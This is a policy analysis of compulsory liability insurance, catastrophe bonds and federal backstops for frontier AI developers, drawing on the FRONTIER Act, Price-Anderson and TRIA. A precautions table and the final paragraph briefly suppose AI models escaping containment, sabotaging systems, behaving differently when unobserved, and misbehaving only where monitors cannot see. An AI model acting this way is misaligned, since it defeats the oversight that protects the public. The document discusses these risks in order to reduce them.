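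Disclosure could be one of the most useful parts of the plan because outsiders could compare an insurer's assessments of two developers without guessing from their premiums. But insurers that fear liability might write statements too vague to be proved false, so the law would need to specify what an assessment must contain.

Weil and Trout disagree about competition. Weil wants insurers to compete so that any that charge too much lose customers. Trout expects competition to make insurers charge too little for a new risk, and his mandate would almost certainly create a monopoly. If that monopoly were a mutual insurer, the developers would own the company that verifies their safety, which brings back part of the conflict of interest that Weil wants to remove. But because the members would share one another's losses, they would have a stronger reason than an independent verification organization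 (IVO) to reject a careless developer.

### The law in December 2026

No US law appears to require frontier developers to insure against harm from their models. The most detailed federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have them hire independent verification organizations (IVOs) instead. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

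The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would put the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would examine how the developer uses its models internally and report at least every six months. The government would receive each report at the same time as the developer. By contrast, when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could have blocked publication.

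The IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. An IVO would probably struggle to make that comparison consistently, whereas an insurer would only have to estimate what it might pay in claims.

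To address the conflict of interest, the FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and an IVO can lose its license if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. The government can also order a second assessment to check the first. This partly answers Weil, because a second assessment could expose a lenient IVO before any disaster, whereas an insurer may learn of its mistake only from a claim.

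But the bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property could not sue the IVO. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which advocates the IVO model, praises the idea of competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", but under this bill the main penalty an IVO would face for a disaster is losing its license.

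Weil thinks an amendment could connect this system to compulsory insurance. It would need careful drafting. Read literally, the immunity covers all claims "relating to" a catastrophe, so an insurer licensed as an IVO might use it to refuse payment. The independence rule would also seem to disqualify a mutual insurer owned by developers.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would leave general laws in place, which should include ordinary tort law. A state could perhaps still require developers to carry insurance, but the bill might override a state law that required the insurer to audit them.

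The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23. A month later, Kelley (2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*) reported that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. On September 17, Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) wrote that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have become law since.

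Connecticut has enacted a smaller program as part of a broad AI law that its governor signed in May 2026. The law's IVO pilot starts on July 1, 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Fathom describes the program as voluntary, with IVOs checking AI products against state safety standards. According to Weil, certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. An insurer might give credit for the certificate, but approval of one product would be weak evidence of how a frontier developer trains its next model.

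California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. Like any safe harbor, this would have left insurers with little liability to price. In Weil's view, a shield also encourages developers to take only the precautions needed to qualify for it, whereas liability would reward any precaution that reduced the risk at reasonable cost.

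### Anthropic's position on liability

Anthropic (2026) rejected that kind of bargain in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. It wrote that compliance with federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law, and that courts should read any federal limits on state law narrowly. Both positions would preserve the lawsuits that insurance premiums depend on.

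Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their tests and risk reports. The evaluator would be more like an IVO than like an insurer with its own money at stake. When Anthropic asked for mandatory checks on AI in late November, Sellers suggested that Anthropic's position on liability might matter most to insurers.

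Anthropic does not appear to have taken a public position on compulsory insurance, which is a separate question from whether it accepts liability. Its share prospectus warns about insurers' capacity, and it could cite that warning to argue against a very high minimum coverage requirement. OpenAI has taken a narrower view of its own liability in at least one case, the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting.

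### Whether premiums would be guesses

In 2025, Weil and Arnold compared liability to a carbon price, because both make companies pay for harm to others. But they rejected a tax on AI risk as impractical, since nobody can measure the risk in advance. That objection seems to count against Weil's later proposal, because a compulsory premium looks much like such a tax, except that a private company sets the rate.

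An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it sets the rate too low. Weil relies on competition to stop it from charging too much, but under Trout's mandate the developer might have no other insurer to buy from. A mutual would return any overcharge to its members as a group, though not necessarily to the member that had overpaid. A joint underwriting association would need a regulator to review its prices.

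Trout replies that a government agency would also struggle to assess these risks, because the developers have nearly all the expertise. He adds that when insurers can't price a precaution, they can make it a condition of cover. For example, they could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. This approach works for precautions that experts already trust, such as cutting test environments off from the internet, but it doesn't help an insurer decide how much testing for deception is enough.

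### The cost to smaller developers

Insurers gave Trout rates of 6% to 10% for smaller amounts of catastrophe cover. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The table compares that cost with the revenue of Anthropic and of two hypothetical developers just above the FRONTIER Act's size thresholds.

| Developer | Revenue per year | Premium as a share of revenue |
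|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace | $68 billion | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Just above the "very large" threshold | $1.7 billion | 7% to 12% |
| Just above the "large" threshold | $17 million | 7 to 12 times revenue |

The last developer would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so it would not be a struggling startup, but the premium would still equal 36% to 60% of that spending. Trout would limit the mandate to frontier developers, and suggests that if it did reach smaller ones, the required cover could rise with their activity. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, similarly defends its thresholds in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, saying that the bill targets only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

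Weil is less troubled by high premiums. He thinks the system is working if a company has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford the premium for its current work. That view is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger. But if most of the premium is a charge for uncertainty or scarce capital, it could drive out a careful small developer while a careless large one pays easily.

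Exempting small developers also has a drawback, because they are the least able to pay for the harm they cause. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire an IVO covers only developers that exceed both its revenue and spending thresholds, so one that had spent $20 billion of investors' money but sold nothing would be exempt. An insurance mandate with the same thresholds would exempt it too. A threshold based on spending or computing power alone would work better.

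### Lobbying and weaker public rules

A mandate would create an insurer with a strong interest in limiting developers' liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people balance insurers' lawyers within bar associations, and that courts in many places take a defendant's insurance into account, which tends to raise damages. Trout also cites a study of the major US tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence.

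The study is the best of these. Higher damages would give the insurer more reason to lobby, so the second reply may support the objection. The insurance industry in those decades also had many companies with different interests, whereas an AI mutual could combine the political influence of the largest developers.

Trout favors a monopoly insurer but identifies a related danger. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so the insurer could limit claims by making sure that every developer met the usual standard and that the standard stayed low. It might even oppose safety research that would raise the standard. To prevent this, Trout proposes liability without fault.

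Legislators might also put off direct regulation because they expect insurers to handle the problem, as Schwarcz and Wolff think happened in cybersecurity. Trout calls the concern well warranted but argues that private rules can also support public ones, since insurers sometimes test a safety measure and then lobby to make it compulsory.

Requiring insurance seems less risky if the same law also lets the government intervene directly. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. An insurer could only cancel the policy, and a developer might keep training for weeks while it disputed the cancellation. Adding an insurance mandate to the bill would keep the suspension power, whereas passing the mandate alone would leave the government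 waiting for a private insurer to act.

### Whether developers would move abroad

A developer could train its models in a country that doesn't require insurance. A US mandate could still apply to it if insurance were a condition of selling in the US, much as ports require proof of insurance from foreign ships. Anthropic, for example, would be unlikely to give up its American customers to save $200 million a year on insurance. The insurer's safety rules might burden developers more than the premium, especially if they delayed releases while foreign competitors went ahead.

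A rule tied to sales would have less effect on a company that used a model only inside its own offices abroad, or that published the model's weights for free, because it would have no American sales to lose. US courts might also struggle to collect damages from the company, and an insurer that expected few claims would charge a low premium. Governments would have to agree on similar requirements to cover such cases. Even then, they would need access to the developer's computing records to find a model it had never released.

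## Who pays for losses beyond private insurers' capacity

Trout's preferred mandate would require frontier developers to carry about $2 billion of cover, but an AI disaster could cost hundreds of times as much. Under different proposals, investors, rival developers or taxpayers would pay the rest. Any of these schemes could help victims, but a scheme gives a developer a reason to be safer only if the developer's charge depends on the danger it creates.

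### What private insurers could pay

The largest property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies combine several policies, and Trout estimates that any one company could buy at most about $20 billion in coverage. He expects insurers to offer little more than $500 million for AI catastrophes.

US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus (assets minus what they owe) of about $1.1 trillion. That surplus already backs their policies on the country's houses, cars and businesses. Trout estimates that the limits on all these policies total $30 trillion to $45 trillion, so insurers could commit only a small part of the surplus to covering AI risks.

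Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, according to Weil. That is 800 times the most one company could insure and nearly 15 times the insurance industry's whole surplus.

A premium can't reflect losses that the insurer would never pay. If p is the yearly chance of a disaster, L the harm and M the policy limit, then

expected claims = p × (L or M, whichever is smaller)

Suppose two developers each have $20 billion of cover and a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster, which would cost $20 billion for one developer and $2 trillion for the other. The insurer expects to pay $20 million a year for each, so it charges them the same premium. If the more dangerous developer halves its chance of a disaster, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year, but its expected claims fall by only $10 million. If it instead limits the damage to $200 billion, it prevents $1.8 billion of expected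 harm a year but gets no discount.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane and earthquake risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI, which would work like this:

1. Investors buy the bond, and a separate legal entity holds their money in safe assets as collateral.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which serves as its premium.
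3. If an agreed disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money.
4. If the bond expires first, the investors get their money back.

The bond's money is set aside from the start, so victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent. But the bond must define precisely which disaster triggers a payout. A court judgment is an accurate trigger, but victims could wait years for one. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, would release the money sooner but might not match the real harm. The bond could also pay out when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. Nobody would then have to prove which developer was at fault, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless one's failure. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two triggers, so that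 a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on its score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, so safer developers would be rewarded with lower surcharges. An industry consortium or standards body would compile the scores from audits and outside evaluations. The index doesn't exist yet, and the weaknesses of those audits and evaluations would also affect its scores. METR doubted that the methods in Anthropic's August risk report would detect a higher risk, so a score based on similar evidence might not distinguish a safe developer from a dangerous one.

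The proposed price starts from a guess that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. AI Frontiers adds four to six times that amount because the risk is new and hard to model:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support between $357 million ($50 million ÷ 0.14) and $500 million ($50 million ÷ 0.10) of cover. Investors usually define the multiple as the whole coupon divided by the expected loss. That definition gives a coupon of 8% to 12% and a similar range of cover, $417 million to $625 million.

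The table compares the $500 million with some large disasters. The Fukushima figure covers harm to the public and comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The modeled attack comes from the US terrorism insurance program.

| Disaster | Cost | Most that $500 million would pay | Most that $20 billion would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Over $90 billion | 0.6% | 22% |
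| Modeled attack on US nuclear plants | Over $240 billion | 0.2% | 8% |
| Covid-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 0.003% | 0.1% |

AI Frontiers expresses hope that the insurance market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion of coverage within years. Even $5 billion would pay for less than 6% of the losses from a disaster as costly as Fukushima, and that coverage would cost developers $500 million to $700 million a year.

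In this formula the coupon is proportional to the expected loss, so a developer that became safe enough to halve its expected loss would pay $5 million instead of $10 million. Few insurance discounts are that steep, but the $5 million saved equals only about 40 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that catastrophe bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance, and that they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors also know far less about a developer's safety than the developer does, so someone still has to audit the developer. An AI disaster would probably also push down technology shares, so investors would lose money on the bond and their other holdings at the same time. AI Frontiers argues that if the bonds failed to sell at a plausible price,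 this would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might only mean that investors didn't understand the bonds.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress addressed a similar problem in 1957. Power companies would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what they owe the public after an accident. The Congressional Research Service and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give the current amounts.

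| Who pays | Amount | What plants pay in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers of the site | $500 million | About $1.5 million a year per site on average |
| Owners of all 95 covered reactors | $15.0 billion, or $158 million per reactor | Nothing |
| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | About $750 million | Nothing |
| Taxpayers, if Congress agrees | No fixed amount | Nothing |

Nuclear plant owners' liability is capped at about $16.3 billion. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year in assessments, so victims could wait almost seven years for the full amount. No accident has yet caused more public harm than private insurance could cover. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million.

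The private insurers do charge for risk, and Trout reports that their inspection ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with INPO's safety index. A 1981 study he cites inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government estimated once in 20,000. Part of the gap may have been the insurers' usual extra charge for uncertainty, but a 1992 study of actual accidents found that their estimate had been more accurate.

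The assessments on other reactors reward safety much less, because a well-run plant pays the same $158 million per reactor as a badly run one. But they do give every owner a reason to care how the others operate.

Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy, and in economic terms they are right, because the public bears any harm above it. The subsidy's value depends on the probability of an accident that exceeds the cap, which nobody knows. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $90 billion accident, of which $73.7 billion is uncovered, the subsidy is worth $737,000 a year per reactor, about half the average site premium. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is worth ten times as much.

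Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note that the system has earned the government a modest net revenue. But no accident has caused losses close to the level at which taxpayers would have to pay, so the revenue doesn't show that the government charged enough. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) adds that the government set its fee for protecting plant owners by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount. An owner could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely.

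### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Before September 11, 2001, US insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover. In 2002, Congress responded by passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to help pay for very large losses.

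The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism and total losses pass a threshold. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the relevant lines, plus 20% of its losses above that deductible. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay the other $400 million. The program covers at most $100 billion of losses a year.

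Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. Carpenter and colleagues explain that if total insured losses stay below a set level, the Treasury must recover some or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial policies. But the surcharge falls on businesses in general, so a landlord who has made a building harder to attack gets no credit for doing so.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues call the federal terrorism insurance program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Insurers still have a reason to price the risk they keep, and Trout finds evidence that they charge some sectors more than others. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that the program has never had to pay for an attack. The program expires at the end of 2027. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Senate passes TRIA extension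 as House-Senate differences await resolution* that by late September 2026, both chambers of Congress had approved seven-year extensions that differed on key thresholds.

TRIA already applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, which could include some that use AI. It presumably would not cover harm that nobody intended.

### A staged backstop for AI

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI catastrophes, modeled on Price-Anderson rather than TRIA. The private side would bear roughly the first $500 million of a loss. An industry-funded pool would pay the next part, up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would cover losses above that.

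The first figure fits what Trout expects private insurers to offer. The pool would be harder to fund than its nuclear equivalent because there are few frontier developers. Five developers would each have to pay $4 billion to raise $20 billion. Anthropic could pay $4 billion from its cash, but that amount is about 30% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

CSIS favors collecting data on AI losses before setting the terms, because Congress would otherwise have to guess how much to promise. The law would also have to specify which model failures count, how large a loss triggers payment, and who certifies the event. If the law is vague, victims of an AI catastrophe could wait as long as the drugmaker Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack, before settling in January 2024.

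CSIS argues that a backstop that never pays out would cost nothing. That may be true of the federal budget, but the promise alone could make developers and insurers less careful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. The CSIS proposal doesn't set a price for the government's share, so how much it would reduce this problem is unclear.

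In effect, the government already provides a free backstop, because it could hardly refuse to help victims after a catastrophe. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues suggest that a formal promise to cover these losses would let the government ask for something in return, such as better security, more disclosure or payments from developers. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of dangerous AI abilities, which no private evaluator could produce. A backstop with these conditions might make developers more careful than they are now.

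### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

Under shared residual liability, all frontier developers would help pay for any catastrophe whose damages exceed what the responsible company can pay. Weil compares this to the nuclear assessments. Suppose a disaster costs $300 billion and the responsible developer can pay $100 billion before going bankrupt. If there were four other developers, each would owe $50 billion.

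The developer responsible for the disaster still pays first, so it has as much reason to be careful as before. The other developers gain a reason to monitor it. If the yearly chance of this disaster is 0.1%, each of them faces an expected cost of $50 million a year from a rival's carelessness. But they can't do much about that risk unless they also get the right to inspect the rival or see what inspectors found, and developers guard their secrets closely.

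Equal shares would also be unfair to a developer that runs few risks. The law could instead base each share on computing power or on an independent safety grade, which would bring back the problem of measuring safety. Each share would need a cap, since a $50 billion bill could bankrupt a second company. Investors might refuse to lend to any AI developer just after a disaster, so the pool could be worth much less than expected when victims needed it.

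### A fee based on the whole risk

Trout's 2024 paper proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each training run above a set size, and that the government insure them against disasters that private companies can't cover. The fee could reflect the whole harm. If experts put the chance that a run leads to a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million. At 1 in 20,000, it would be $50 million.

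A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own, would supply the probabilities. Respondents would give their own estimate and predict what others would answer. Under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, they would earn more for answers that were more common than people had predicted. In theory, respondents earn the most by being honest, provided they expect most others to be honest too. To stop a developer from lowering its own fee, the government could calculate that fee without the answers from the developer's experts.

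The method rewards experts for honesty, but they can still be wrong about an event that has never happened. The fee might also do little to reward careful developers. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, and his sample survey question is about models of a given size. A developer with excellent safeguards would then pay about as much as a careless one with an equally large model, unless the survey also covered each company's safeguards.

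Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with several backers. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. This could help fund research that every developer needs but none wants to pay for alone.

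If a disaster also destroyed the government, the promise of compensation would be worthless. Trout accepts that the fee would then work as a tax on risk, which might still make developers more careful.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages in smaller accidents to make developers pay for uninsurable risks. Suppose one kind of containment failure usually does $10 million of damage but has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. A court could not collect $500 billion after the catastrophe, but it could add about $5 billion in punitive damages each time the failure does only minor harm. The developer would then bear the expected cost of the catastrophe before one happens. A court might consider such an award after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in if it found that the same failure could easily have been far worse.

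In this example, the punitive damages are 500 times the actual harm. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit multiple are constitutional, and Trout notes in a 2024 paper that Weil's idea would require a major change in the law. Trout also expects courts to estimate erratically what might have happened, and thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. A developer facing a $5 billion penalty would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses, unless the law punished concealment even more heavily.

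Punitive damages might not affect premiums much, because some US states don't let insurers pay them. In those states, the developer would pay them itself. That would probably deter the developer more than an insured loss would, but it would give the insurer no extra reason to inspect the developer.

### Whether ordinary precautions also prevent catastrophes

If Weil is right that ordinary precautions also prevent catastrophes, insurance could reduce the worst risks without pricing them. Trout similarly expects measures against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of human extinction, which nobody can insure, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. The argument seems much stronger for some precautions than for others, but this is a judgment, since no one has the claims data to test it.

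| Precaution | Ordinary claims it could prevent | Catastrophe it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting test environments off from the internet | Break-ins at other companies | A more capable model escaping |
| Limiting and monitoring agents | Deleted files, leaked data | Large-scale sabotage |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Few, because victims may never trace an attack to the theft | Criminals using a model without safeguards |
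| Blocking help with biological weapons | Almost none | An engineered pandemic |
| Checking whether a model behaves differently when unobserved | Few | A model that waits until nobody can stop it |

Containment and monitoring fit Weil's argument well, while security fits it less well. A thief might use a stolen model for ordinary fraud, but the victims would have trouble connecting their losses to the developer, so the insurer would save little by preventing the theft. Safeguards against biological weapons are the clearest exception to the argument. They could prevent one of the worst disasters people fear from AI, yet an insurer might see no fall in claims for decades.

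Even where the same precaution reduces both insured claims and catastrophic harm, insurers may pay for too little of it. Suppose basic containment costs $5 million a year and prevents $20 million in insured claims. Stronger containment costs another $50 million and prevents only $2 million more in claims, but it also prevents $500 million a year in expected catastrophic harm. An insurer would have a financial reason to reward the basic version but not the stronger one.

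A falling number of claims can also hide a growing danger. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its refining processes were safe. Everyday injuries and the explosion had different causes, so the drop in injuries was little evidence that an explosion had become less likely. An AI insurer could make the same mistake if it rewarded a developer for fewer visible incidents. In the worst case, the developer might earn its discount by training a model to avoid misbehavior that monitors catch, while the model continued to misbehave in ways they missed.
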